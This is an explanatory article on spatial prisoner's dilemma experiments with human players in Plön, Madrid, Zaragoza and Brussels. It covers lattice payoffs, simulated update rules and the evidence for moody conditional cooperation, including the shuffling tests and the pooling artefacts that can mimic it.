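# Moody conditional cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma experiments: what players did, what they earned and whether they learned

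## The prisoner's dilemma on a lattice

Moody conditional cooperation is a pattern of play in repeated games of cooperation. A player who follows it is more likely to cooperate when more neighbours cooperated in the previous round, but mainly if the player also cooperated in that round. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) named the pattern in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, which describes an experiment in Madrid where 169 people played a prisoner's dilemma on a grid. They reported that moody conditional cooperators earned about as much, on average, as people who nearly always cooperated and people who nearly always defected. If so, players had little reason to change how they played, which raises the question of whether they learn from experience in such a game at all.

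### The game and its payoffs

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the "temptation", and the cooperator gets S. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S. Defecting therefore earns more whether the other player cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S), so a player who cares only about their own payoff defects. Yet two such players get only P each, less than the R each would have got if both had cooperated. Researchers who study the repeated game usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every time.

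The weak prisoner's dilemma sets P equal to S. In Madrid the payoffs were T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0, in euro cents. A player facing a defector earns nothing either way, so defecting earns more only against a cooperator. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. The ordinary game has only one, mutual defection, but in the weak version a cooperator paired with a defector is also an equilibrium, as Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Grujić and colleagues chose the weak version because it gives cooperation its best chance.

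### One action, eight neighbours

A lattice game places each player on a square of a grid. The grid wraps around, left edge to right and top to bottom, so nobody sits on a border. In the version most relevant here, every player has eight neighbours, on the adjacent squares, including diagonals. Each round, a player picks one action to use against all eight neighbours and earns the sum of the payoffs from the eight two-player games.

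Suppose that k of a player's eight neighbours cooperate. With the Madrid payoffs, the player earns 7 cents from each of them by cooperating or 10 cents by defecting, and nothing from the other neighbours either way. Cooperating therefore costs the player 3k cents. It also earns each cooperating neighbour 7 cents instead of 0 and each defecting neighbour 10 cents instead of 0, which raises the neighbours' total earnings by 7k + 10(8 − k) = 80 − 3k cents.

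| Cooperating neighbours (k) | A cooperator earns | A defector earns | Cost of cooperating | Gain to the eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 | 6 | 74 |
| 4 | 28 | 40 | 12 | 68 |
| 8 | 56 | 80 | 24 | 56 |

The prisoner's dilemma on a lattice resembles what economists call a public goods game, in which a player bears a private cost to provide a larger benefit to the group. In the usual laboratory version, group members pay into a common pot, the experimenter multiplies the money, and everyone gets an equal share whether they paid or not. Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012) compared the payoffs of the two games in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*. In a standard public goods game, a player with k contributors among the others receives bk by holding back and bk − c by contributing, where c is the net cost of contributing.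 On the lattice, where k is the number of cooperators among a player's eight neighbours, a defector receives (T − P)k + 8P and a cooperator receives (R − S)k + 8S. Subtracting the constant 8P from both gives payoffs of the same form, bk for the defector and b′k − c for the cooperator, with b = T − P, b′ = R − S and c = 8(P − S).

The one difference is that b and b′ are not equal. In the standard game, contributing costs the same whatever the others do. With the Madrid numbers, b is 10, b′ is 7 and c is zero, so cooperating costs a player 3 cents for each neighbour who also cooperates, with no fixed cost. A selfish player therefore gains most by defecting when all the neighbours cooperate, which is also when a conditional cooperator is most inclined to cooperate.

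The groups also overlap. In an ordinary public goods experiment, four people share one pot, but on the lattice each player is at the centre of a group of nine and belongs to eight other groups, each centred on a neighbour. Two adjacent players have at most four neighbours in common. The single action also prevents targeted retaliation, because a player who wants to punish one defector has to defect on the other seven neighbours too.

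### Why theorists expected fixed neighbours to help

When a prisoner's dilemma is played in a population without structure, where everyone meets everyone, defectors always earn more than cooperators. In replicator dynamics, the standard model of how strategies spread according to what they earn, a strategy's share of the population grows whenever it earns more than the average. Cooperators therefore die out from any mixed starting point.

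In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published a simulation with a different result. In each round, every simulated player either cooperated or defected with all its neighbours, added up its payoffs, and then copied the last action of whoever had earned the most in its neighbourhood, itself included. All players updated simultaneously. They had no memory and did not plan ahead. The payoffs were those of a weak dilemma, with R = 1 and T = b, an adjustable number. Under this imitate-the-best rule, cooperators could survive indefinitely.

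The reason is that cooperators earn more when they are next to each other. Nowak (2006) worked through the small cases in *Spatial Games*, and his arithmetic also applies to the Madrid payoffs, where b is 10/7, or about 1.43. A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing while its neighbours earn 10 cents each, so it defects in the next round. In a two-by-two block of cooperators, each has three cooperating neighbours and earns 21 cents, while the best-placed defector outside the block has two and earns 20. The surrounding defectors therefore copy the cooperators, and the block grows to sixteen.

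A large cluster with a straight edge is safer still. Cooperators in the front row have five cooperating neighbours and earn 35 cents, while those in the row behind have eight and earn 56. The defectors facing them have three cooperating neighbours and earn 30, so they switch to cooperation when they see the front row earning 35. In general, the front advances when 5 exceeds 3b, which means b is below 5/3. When b is between 5/3 and 8/3, the front stands still because the front-row cooperators still have neighbours behind them who earn 8, more than the defectors' 3b.

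Defectors can also invade, but only to a limited extent. At the Madrid payoffs, a single defector among cooperators earns 80 cents, the highest score any of its eight neighbours can see, so they all copy it. The nine defectors then reduce each other's earnings. The one in the middle gets nothing, and even those at the corners get only 50 cents, less than the 56 that cooperators a little further out earn, so the block of nine stays as it is. Nowak found that cooperators dominate most of the grid when b is below 8/5. Between 8/5 and 5/3, the two strategies keep displacing each other, with about 30% of players cooperating. Above 5/3, defectors take over except for a few surviving clusters of cooperators.

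Fixed neighbours help cooperation survive because cooperators can form clusters and earn most of their payoffs from one another. Theorists came to call this mechanism network reciprocity. Moyano and Sánchez (2008), in *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe how, as more simulations followed, researchers came to believe that spatial structure supports cooperation in general.

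### The trouble with the update rule

That belief depended heavily on the imitate-the-best rule. Under a common alternative, the replicator rule, each player picks one neighbour at random. If that neighbour earned more, the player copies them with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. Moyano and Sánchez found that a population using only this rule on a lattice with four neighbours per player lost all its cooperators at every value of the temptation.

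In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that a lattice often reduced cooperation in the snowdrift game, a milder relative of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating with a defector still beats mutual defection. They thought the game's payoffs kept clusters from growing. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, ran both games under both the imitate-the-best and replicator rules and found that most of the disagreement over whether a lattice helps cooperation came from the rules. With eight neighbours, the lattice stopped helping cooperation at a temptation of about 1.7 times R under imitate-the-best, but at only about 1.15 under the replicator rule. The Madrid ratio of 1.43 falls between the two. Both rules are plausible, but for the game that the 169 people played, imitate-the-best implies a good deal of cooperation and the replicator rule implies none.

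Noise also hurts cooperation. Szabó and Fáth review models that use the Fermi rule, under which player x copies a randomly chosen neighbour y with probability 1 / (1 + exp[(Uₓ − Uᵧ)/K]). U is a player's earnings and K is the amount of noise, so when K is large, players often copy a neighbour who earned less. With four neighbours and K = 0.4, cooperators disappeared once b passed about 1.07. Random updating favours defectors because it roughens the straight fronts along which cooperators advance. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002), an earlier survey of two-player games on lattices, found that spatial structure benefits cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma only in a "small but important parameter range".

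The timing of updates seems to matter far less to Nowak and May's result than what players copy and how reliably they copy it, although some critics suspected that the result depended on everyone moving at once. Foxall and Lanchier (2016), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, analysed a model in which players update one at a time, at random moments, by copying their best-paid neighbour, and space still favoured cooperation. Roca and colleagues likewise found that simultaneous updating mattered in only one corner of the range of games they simulated, mostly snowdrift games.

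Grujić and colleagues ran an experiment because, they argued, more simulation could not reveal which of these rules people use, if any. They kept the set-up as close to Nowak and May's as they could. They also simulated imitate-the-best with the experiment's payoffs and 13 by 13 grid, which gave them a definite result to compare with what people did. In the simulations, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, depending on the starting arrangement, and never at a low level in between.

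### Reciprocity with one round of memory

Unlike the players in these simulations, people can remember what others did to them. According to the theory of direct reciprocity, cooperating can be in a player's own interest when the same partners meet again, because each can respond to the other's past behaviour. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit for tat, which *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe, 2024) defines as cooperating if and only if the other player cooperated in the previous round.

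Tit for tat is a reactive strategy, defined by the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. For tit for tat, these are 1 and 0. Generous tit for tat raises the second probability above zero, which lets two players recover from an accidental defection instead of punishing each other round after round.

A memory-one strategy also depends on the player's own last action, so it needs four probabilities, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The standard example is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats an action after a high payoff and switches after a low one. It therefore cooperates after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and defects after the other two outcomes. Much of the theory still concentrates on memory-one strategies, according to *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff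 in social dilemmas* (2026), although some recent work extends the memory to two or more rounds.

A player chooses one action for all eight neighbours, so they cannot answer each neighbour separately, but they can respond to the context, the number of neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez describe conditional cooperation this way, as the form that reciprocity takes in groups. Economists had measured it well before anyone looked for it on a lattice.

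### Conditional cooperation in a game played once

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) recruited 44 students in Zurich for *Are people conditionally cooperative?* and divided them into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. A student who contributed g tokens earned 20 − g plus 0.4 times the group's total contribution. Each contributed token returned 0.4 to its owner and 1.6 to the whole group. A selfish player would therefore contribute nothing, but each player would earn 32 tokens if everyone contributed fully, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

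The students chose an unconditional contribution and also filled in a table stating what they would give for each possible average contribution of the other three group members, from 0 to 20. A random draw then picked one member of each group, whose contribution was set by applying their table to the other three's unconditional contributions. Any student's table could count, so they had a reason to fill it in honestly. They also knew they would play only once, so they could not build a reputation or encourage others to cooperate later. A table that rose with the others' contributions therefore showed a willingness to match them for its own sake.

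Half of the students, 22 of the 44, were conditional cooperators in this sense. Thirteen, about 30%, were free riders who entered zero in all 21 rows. Six, or 14%, roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and just 11.9% of the group's entries were higher than what the others gave. Fischbacher and colleagues called this tendency to give less than the others a self-serving bias.

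Fischbacher and colleagues used conditional cooperation to explain why contributions fall in almost every repeated public goods experiment. Suppose a group has one free rider and three people who each match the average of what the others gave in the previous round. If the three start at 10 tokens, each sees an average of 6.7 and gives that next, then 4.4, then 3. Contributions shrink by a third every round, although nobody has changed their rule, and they would shrink faster with a self-serving bias. A decline in cooperation is therefore weak evidence that players are learning to defect. Fischbacher and colleagues had some reason to think the rules were stable, since students who filled in a hypothetical table after the experiment gave almost the same answers as before. They could not test whether a person's own previous move also matters, because people played the game only once.

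## Three lattice experiments with human players

Most of the evidence about how people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a lattice comes from three experiments, called Plön, Madrid and Zaragoza after the places where the teams worked. In all three, students or school pupils took part in person and for money. Each round, they chose one action to play against all their neighbours, then saw what each neighbour had done and earned. This was enough information either to respond to their neighbours' actions or to copy the highest earner, as Nowak and May's simulated players did. Each experiment also had a control treatment in which players got new neighbours every round, which prevented clusters of cooperators from lasting.

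### Plön

*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) reports on 400 first-semester biology students recruited at the universities of Kiel, Cologne and Bonn in 2003 and 2004. The Max Planck institute in Plön organised the sessions. The students played in 25 groups of 16, each on a 4 by 4 lattice where everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds. In the other ten, which served as the control, every player moved to a random position each round. Nobody played in more than one group, so players in both treatments were equally inexperienced.

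The Plön experiment used a strict prisoner's dilemma, with T = 40, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0 euro cents. Whatever a neighbour does, cooperating costs the player 10 cents and earns the neighbour 30 more. With four neighbours, a player who cooperates gives up 40 cents a round, and the neighbours together earn €1.20 more. Over 25 rounds, each student would make €30 if everyone always cooperated and €10 if everyone always defected. The students started with nothing and received their earnings in cash.

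Each student sat behind a partition with a box that had YES and NO buttons, where YES meant cooperating. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues report in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, where the three teams later compared their data, that the Plön instructions called the actions cooperative and non-cooperative. A small display identified each neighbour by letter and showed that neighbour's last choice and earnings. Students with fixed neighbours saw the same four letters every time. Those in the control treatment saw the letters change and knew nothing about how their next neighbours had just played. Everyone knew which treatment they were in.

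Cooperation began at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with changing ones, then fell in both treatments. Traulsen and colleagues found a significant difference between the two only in round 4, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for testing every round. They saw no stable clusters of cooperators.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the same data more systematically in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. They found no significant difference between fixed and changing neighbours in the level of cooperation, its rate of decline, how often each student cooperated or how much each earned. The median student earned €15.4 with fixed neighbours and €15.0 with changing ones, so fixed neighbours helped little, if at all, in Plön. Average earnings in this game rise linearly from €10 with no cooperation to €30 with full cooperation,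 so if the medians are close to the means, they correspond to roughly 27% and 25% cooperation over the whole session.

### Madrid

A lattice of 16 people leaves little room for clusters, and Grujić and colleagues wanted one closer in size to those in the simulations. They put 169 students on a single 13 by 13 lattice, each with eight neighbours. About 500 people applied, the team selected 225, and 178 came to the engineering campus of Universidad Carlos III. Because the lattice had to be square, the last nine to arrive went home with their €10 show-up fee. *Predicting human cooperation* (2024), which reuses the data to test a model of decision-making, gives the players' ages as 18 to 26.

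The same people played all three parts of the session in order: 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 control rounds with reshuffled neighbours, and 58 rounds with a new set of fixed neighbours. The organisers explained the three parts to the players, but drew the number of rounds in each at random from between 40 and 60 so that nobody could tell when a part would end. The instructions never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma and called the two actions blue and yellow. Players sat in 11 computer rooms with cardboard panels between them. Total earnings, including the show-up fee, ranged from €18 to €45 for about an hour and a half of play.

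In the Madrid experiment, 169 people moved at once and one slow player could hold up everyone else, so the team limited each round to 30 seconds. If a player missed the limit, the computer repeated that player's last action with a probability of 80% and otherwise chose the opposite action. The computer made at most four of the 169 choices in more than 90% of rounds, and never more than eight. The team had also found in simulations that players following a rule of their own hardly affected the outcome if they made up less than 10% of the group, so the missed moves are not a serious worry.

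In the first part, cooperation began above 50% and fell for about 25 rounds before levelling off near 20%. In the control, it fluctuated around 20% from the start. When the players got fixed neighbours again, cooperation jumped to 32%, then fell back to about the same level faster than the first time.

### Zaragoza

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest of the three experiments. On 20 December 2011, 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 played online from the computer rooms of 42 schools across Aragón. The researchers assigned 625 of them to a 25 by 25 lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played at the same time on a heterogeneous network, where players had between two and 16 neighbours. The share of players with k neighbours was proportional to k to the power −2.7. By that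 formula, more than half had only two neighbours, while a few "hubs" had many. Simulations had suggested that such networks would especially favour cooperation.

The payoffs were the same as in Madrid, but in experimental units that the organisers converted into euros at the end. The pupils played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with reshuffled ones, and total earnings ranged from €2.49 to €40.48. Up to 20 pupils shared a room, so to stop them from usefully copying from the next screen, the team spread them randomly over the two networks and gave each pupil one of five pairs of colours for the two actions.

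On the heterogeneous network, a pupil with 16 neighbours played 16 games a round and so tended to earn more than a pupil with two, whatever either did. The screen therefore scaled each neighbour's earnings to the viewer's own number of neighbours. If a neighbour with two neighbours had earned 10 units, for example, a pupil with five saw 25. This made earnings comparable and hid how many neighbours anyone else had.

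Pupils had 20 seconds to choose, after which the computer repeated their last action with a probability of 90%. The computer made about 10% of all moves, a far larger share than in Madrid. These moves should still have little effect on the overall level of cooperation. If slow pupils cooperated 30% of the time, like the others, the computer would have cooperated for them 34% of the time, which raises the total by less than half a percentage point. The automatic moves matter more for measuring how strongly people's choices depend on their own previous action, because they make players look more consistent than they were.

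On both networks, cooperation started at around 60%, dropped quickly to about 40% and then drifted down to about 30%. The two curves are nearly identical. The distributions of how often individual pupils cooperated are also nearly identical, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them. They also found no significant trend in cooperation with the number of neighbours a pupil had, although the network had too few hubs for a precise estimate. In the control treatment, cooperation was already low in the opening rounds.

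| | Plön | Madrid | Zaragoza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 400 university students | 169 university students | 1,229 school pupils |
| Groups | 25 groups of 16 | One group of 169 | One group of 625, one of 604 |
| Network | 4 × 4 lattice | 13 × 13 lattice | 25 × 25 lattice; heterogeneous network |
| Neighbours per player | 4 | 8 | 4 on the lattice; 2 to 16 on the other network |
| T, R, P, S | 40, 30, 10, 0 cents | 10, 7, 0, 0 cents | 10, 7, 0, 0 units |
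| Names of the actions | Cooperative or not | Colours | Colours |
| Rounds with fixed neighbours | 25 | 47, and later 58 | 51 |
| Rounds with reshuffled neighbours | 25, with other people | 60, with the same people | 59, with the same people |
| Cooperation with fixed neighbours | About 70%, falling to about 15% | Above 50%, falling to about 20%; then 32%, falling to about 20% | About 60%, falling to about 30% |

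The differences in cooperation levels between the three experiments are hard to interpret because the experiments differed in many other ways. In their joint comparison, Grujić and colleagues suggest that the word "cooperative" in the instructions may partly explain Plön's high initial level. They also expect less cooperation in a strict dilemma, where cooperating earns less than defecting even when every neighbour defects. Plön's final level, the lowest of the three, would fit that expectation.

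### Whether fixed neighbours helped

All three teams concluded that fixed neighbours did not raise cooperation. Plön is the cleanest test, because separate groups of newcomers played each treatment, with at least ten groups in each. But its lattice was so small that each player had only 15 possible neighbours. Even in the control treatment, any given person had a 4 in 15 chance of being a neighbour in the next round, and two players in the same group would have met between six and seven times on average over the 25 rounds. In Madrid the chance was 8 in 168, or about 5%, and in Zaragoza it was below 1%. Reshuffling in Plön therefore separated people much less thoroughly, and the fixed groups had little space to form clusters. Both features would make a real benefit of fixed neighbours harder to detect. In their reanalysis of the Plön data, Grujić and colleagues accept that a larger lattice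 might give a different result, but they think it unlikely because the players switched actions at random too often for a cluster to survive.

The Madrid and Zaragoza experiments had room for clusters, but the people who played the control treatment had already played about 50 rounds with fixed neighbours. The teams reused them because recruiting a second crowd of the same size would have been very expensive. A difference between the treatments could therefore come from experience instead of from whether the neighbours were fixed. Grujić and colleagues took the steady 20% cooperation in the Madrid control as a sign that players saw no point in cooperating with people who would be gone in the next round. The Plön results make this doubtful, because newcomers there began at 70.6% although they too knew that their neighbours would change. The Madrid players probably skipped the early burst of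 cooperation at least partly because they had already seen one fail. The joint comparison leaves out the control treatments because the different designs make them very difficult to compare.

The flaw weakens the teams' conclusion less than it might seem to. If experience lowers cooperation, using experienced players would have lowered cooperation in the control treatment and made fixed neighbours look better by comparison. Even with that possible advantage, fixed neighbours in Madrid produced no more cooperation in the long run than reshuffled ones. In Zaragoza, removing fixed neighbours did not cause the sharp drop one would expect if they had been sustaining cooperation.

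The third part of the Madrid session is more informative, because the players were experienced both before and after the change. Cooperation rose from about 20% to 32% when their neighbours became fixed again. A fresh start cannot fully explain this rise, since the control was also a fresh start and produced no similar increase. Grujić and colleagues suggest that some players hoped to get cooperation going again. Fixed neighbours therefore seem to encourage people to try cooperating, even though the attempt soon collapsed. However, this rise was seen only once, in one session, and nobody repeated the sequence with other people.

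Relying on a single large session is a more general problem in Madrid and Zaragoza. Players on a lattice influence one another, so 169 players do not provide 169 independent observations of the lattice's level of cooperation. The 15 fixed groups in Plön show how much results vary between groups, whereas each large lattice was one group. The joint comparison gives this problem little weight on the grounds that an individual player faces the same situation however many sessions there are. That is a fair answer for measuring individual behaviour, but a weaker one for the overall level of cooperation, which depends on how a particular group interacts. Unlike the other two experiments, Madrid had many players who never cooperated, and the teams could not explain why. However, cooperation in Madrid settled at a similar level in both arrangements, and Zaragoza's two networks had nearly the same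 cooperation curve even though entirely different pupils played on each.

The two Zaragoza networks make a good comparison because the pupils were assigned to them at random, played at the same time and were equally inexperienced. The comparison gives good evidence that, with these payoffs, uneven numbers of neighbours do not help people cooperate, although many simulations had predicted that they would. Because both groups had fixed neighbours, it cannot show whether keeping the same neighbours helps.

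### Were the games long enough?

In *The Future of Social Experimenting*, a commentary that appeared alongside the Plön results, Helbing and Yu (2010) objected that 25 rounds may be too few for cooperation to spread. They started from Traulsen and colleagues' model of their data, in which players either imitate their best-paid neighbour or choose at random. The share of choices that imitation could not explain started at 38% and shrank by about 4% of its value each round, to about 15% by round 25. Random choices break up clusters of cooperators, so cooperation might spread only once such choices are rare. When Helbing and Yu ran the model for longer, cooperation recovered after about 40 rounds, when the unexplained share would be about 8%. They recommended that future experiments last at least 60 rounds or use payoffs that would make cooperation recover sooner.

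The recovery depended on the extra assumption, found in some lattice models, that each player also plays a game against itself. With the Plön payoffs, this would give every cooperator another 30 cents a round and every defector another 10, making cooperation more attractive. The students in Plön played only against their neighbours. Helbing and Yu's simulation therefore shows that a longer version of a somewhat different game could end in more cooperation, if people imitate their best-paid neighbour whenever they are not choosing at random.

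The longer experiments give Helbing and Yu's prediction little support. In Madrid, cooperation stayed flat after about 25 of the first part's 47 rounds and did not recover in the 58 rounds of the third part. In Zaragoza it was still drifting down towards the end of 51 rounds. Neither is an exact test, because the payoffs differed from Plön's and no group played a full 60 rounds with the same neighbours. But if cooperation had failed to recover only because random choices take time to fade, some upturn should have appeared, especially in Madrid, where players had already played 107 rounds when the third part began. Helbing and Yu were right that Plön stopped early. Its 25 rounds are about as long as the initial decline in Madrid, and Traulsen and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour was still changing when the games ended, so Plön's final level of cooperation is best read as a point in an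 unfinished decline.

In their commentary, Helbing and Yu also questioned whether the random choices were mistakes. In their simulations without self-interactions, the average player earned more over 25 rounds when some choices were random than when everyone imitated perfectly, because pure imitation soon wiped out most cooperation. They suggested that this might be why the students switched so often. But a student who switched to cooperation still gave up 40 cents that round, so higher average earnings do not explain why any one student would do it. Helbing and Yu also pointed to studies in which obesity, smoking and happiness appeared to spread through social networks, and argued that people may well imitate those around them, but only over more than 25 interactions.

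### The payoffs

The choice of payoffs limits the teams' conclusion more than the length of the games does. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, found that cooperation stayed high on fixed networks when the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating exceeded the number of neighbours, and decayed when it did not or when they reshuffled the players. Simulations in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* similarly show that, with two neighbours, fixed networks have an advantage when the ratio is 6 but not when it is 2. Hokkaido University's *Is punishment as effective as we think?* describes another experiment in which a cluster of cooperators survived 50 rounds when opponents were fixed, but defectors prevailed when opponents were reshuffled.

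In Plön, cooperating gave each neighbour 30 cents at a cost of 10, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, and every player had four neighbours. Cooperation should have decayed there under Rand and colleagues' rule, whether or not the neighbours were fixed. The Madrid and Zaragoza payoffs have no single ratio to check against the rule, because the cost of cooperating depended on what the neighbour did.

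## What moody conditional cooperation is and how it was measured

Fixed neighbours did little to raise the overall level of cooperation, but players may still have responded to what their neighbours did. To check, the teams grouped every choice by whether the player had cooperated in the previous round and how many of their neighbours had. They found the moody pattern by calculating how often players cooperated in each group.

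### The rule

After defecting, a player who follows the rule cooperates with probability q, whatever the neighbours did. After cooperating, the same player cooperates again with probability

(1 − x)p₀ + x·p₁

where x is the fraction of neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. The probability is p₀ if none of them cooperated and p₁ if all of them did. Because p₀ is less than p₁, it rises in a straight line in between. Grujić and colleagues wrote the rule this way for a mathematical model of the Madrid players.

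A player with eight neighbours can face nine contexts after either action, so the most general rule with one round of memory would need 18 probabilities. The straight lines reduce these to three. With a single neighbour, x is either 0 or 1, and the rule becomes a memory-one strategy. The player cooperates with probability p₁ after mutual cooperation, p₀ after cooperating with a defector, and q after defecting, whatever the neighbour did.

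For the first Madrid run with fixed neighbours, the values were q = 0.26, p₀ = 0.44 and p₁ = 0.60. For the second, they were q = 0.21, p₀ = 0.34 and p₁ = 0.98. If half of a player's neighbours cooperated in a round of the second run, the player's chance of cooperating in the next round would be 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.66 after cooperating and 0.21 after defecting, about a threefold difference.

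Each extra cooperating neighbour adds 2 percentage points to the chance of cooperating again in the first run and 8 points in the second. The two lines cross when about 21% of the neighbours cooperate, which is close to the usual level of cooperation in Madrid. At that point, both give a 47% chance of cooperating again. The runs differ mainly in neighbourhoods with many cooperators, which were rare. If each neighbour cooperated a fifth of the time, independently of the others, four or more of the eight would cooperate in only about 6% of rounds. The value of 0.98 therefore comes mostly from extending a line to neighbourhoods that players hardly ever saw.

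### How much the neighbours mattered

In their model of the Madrid experiment, Grujić and colleagues assumed that players who had just defected were equally likely to cooperate next however many of their neighbours had cooperated, although in the data this probability fell slightly as more neighbours cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted the Zaragoza data with a probability of cooperating that could vary linearly with the number of cooperating neighbours, both after cooperation and after defection.

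| | Chance of cooperating after cooperating | Chance of cooperating after defecting | Gap when half the neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, first run | 0.44 + 0.16x | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Madrid, second run | 0.34 + 0.64x | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Zaragoza, lattice | 0.457 + 0.122x | 0.350 − 0.149x | 0.24 |
| Zaragoza, heterogeneous network | 0.475 + 0.126x | 0.309 − 0.027x | 0.24 |

On the Zaragoza lattice, a pupil's own last action mattered more than the neighbours' actions in almost every context. When two of the four neighbours had cooperated, pupils who had cooperated did so again 52% of the time, while pupils who had defected switched to cooperation 28% of the time, a gap of 24 points. The neighbours' actions had a smaller effect. When all four had cooperated rather than none, pupils who had cooperated were 12 points more likely to do so again, and pupils who had defected were 15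 points less likely to switch. The exception was when no neighbour had cooperated, where the gap between the two groups was 11 points, about the same size as the neighbours' effect.

The two slopes nearly cancel out across all pupils. *Gender Differences in Cooperation* (Molina, Giménez-Nadal and colleagues, 2013), a reanalysis of the Zaragoza data, reports that pupils cooperated in 38.6% of their choices with fixed neighbours. Weighting the two lattice lines by that figure gives an overall slope of about −0.04, so pupils as a whole were no more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had done so. The response to neighbours appears only after separating pupils who had just cooperated from those who had just defected.

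Grujić and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the Plön data. As the number of cooperating neighbours rose, students who had just cooperated became more likely to cooperate, and those who had just defected became less likely to. When the reanalysis ignored the student's own last action, it found that cooperation did not depend significantly on the neighbours.

The three teams' joint comparison found that, after a player had cooperated, the line was considerably steeper in Plön than in Zaragoza or the first Madrid run. Plön students were much less likely to keep cooperating when all their neighbours defected. Grujić and colleagues suggest that the payoffs, the wording of the instructions or both may explain the difference. Plön was the only site where a player surrounded by defectors earned less by cooperating than by defecting. The payoffs may also have flattened the line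 in Madrid and Zaragoza, where players gave up more by cooperating as more of their neighbours cooperated.

A later experiment in Brussels also found a strong link between a player's last action and the next one. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play 50 rounds in groups of 16, with four neighbours each. In their regression, having cooperated in the previous round raised the chance of cooperating by 35 percentage points. Each cooperating neighbour raised it by 2.7 points, or 11 for all four. The regression assumes that neighbours have the same effect whether the player last cooperated or defected, so it cannot test whether the effect differs, but Grujić and Lenaerts saw the moody pattern when they plotted the two cases separately.

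In Zaragoza, the computer made about a tenth of the moves, repeating the pupil's last action 90% of the time. These automatic moves had a gap of 80 points between the two lines, which adds 8 points to the gap for all moves. Unless the team left them out of the fits, the gap in the pupils' own choices was closer to 18 points than 24 when half the neighbours cooperated. In Brussels, players who ran out of time only got a warning, so the gap came entirely from their own choices, and it was larger than in Zaragoza.

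### The shuffling test

A line can slope by chance, so the teams checked what the data would look like if neighbours had no influence. They moved each player's complete sequence of actions to a random position on the lattice. This gave every player new "neighbours", whose actions came from the same rounds but whom the player had mostly never faced. They counted how many of these new neighbours had cooperated in each round, sorted the choices as before and recomputed the two lines. They repeated this 1,000 times for Madrid and a million times for Zaragoza, and averaged the results.

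After shuffling, both lines were flat, so the link between players' choices and their neighbours' actions in the real data was not due to chance alone.

However, shuffling leaves every action in its original round, so it cannot remove anything that affects the whole group at once. In Plön, the shuffled data still showed a weak version of the moody pattern until Grujić and colleagues dropped the first two rounds, after which the lines were flat. Cooperation was high everywhere at the start, so early cooperators had cooperative "neighbours" wherever the shuffle put them.

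The test also cannot show who was responding to whom. A player who cooperates often may encourage the neighbours to cooperate, and would then be surrounded by cooperators without having responded to them. The control treatments help to distinguish these possibilities, because a player's current neighbours would probably be gone in the next round. In the Madrid control, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated were less likely to do so again when more of their neighbours had cooperated, the reverse of what they did with fixed neighbours. Grujić and colleagues concluded that the rising line reflects reciprocity, which is pointless when the people who helped or exploited a player have moved on. In Zaragoza, Molina and colleagues found that pupils cooperated more after their neighbours had earned more, but that this link almost disappeared in the control.

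The Plön experiment fits this explanation less well, because the moody pattern there was very similar with fixed and with changing neighbours. Small groups may be the reason. With only 16 people, what a player's four neighbours had just done was a fair guide to what the next four would do, so responding to the last round still made some sense.

### Fixed habits can look like a mood

After shuffling, players were still more likely to cooperate after cooperating than after defecting, so the gap between the two lines remained. It would have remained whatever its cause because, as Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues point out, moving a player's sequence to another position does not change the order of the actions in it. The test is therefore good evidence that neighbours matter, but it cannot show whether a player's own last action does.

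The gap is weaker evidence for a "mood" than it seems, because the teams pooled the choices of many different people. Suppose half the players cooperate 80% of the time, half cooperate 20% of the time, and nobody pays attention to the previous round. Over 100 rounds, a player of the first kind cooperates 80 times on average and follows 64 of those cooperations with another. A player of the second kind cooperates 20 times and follows 4 of those with another. The pooled rate of cooperation after cooperating is therefore 68 out of 100, or 68%. The two players also defect 100 times between them and follow 16 + 16 of those defections with cooperation, or 32%. The gap is 36 points, even though no player's last action affected the next.

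This happens because most choices that follow a cooperation come from people who cooperate often anyway. If m is the average cooperation rate and V is the variance of individual rates, fixed habits alone produce a gap of V / [m(1 − m)].

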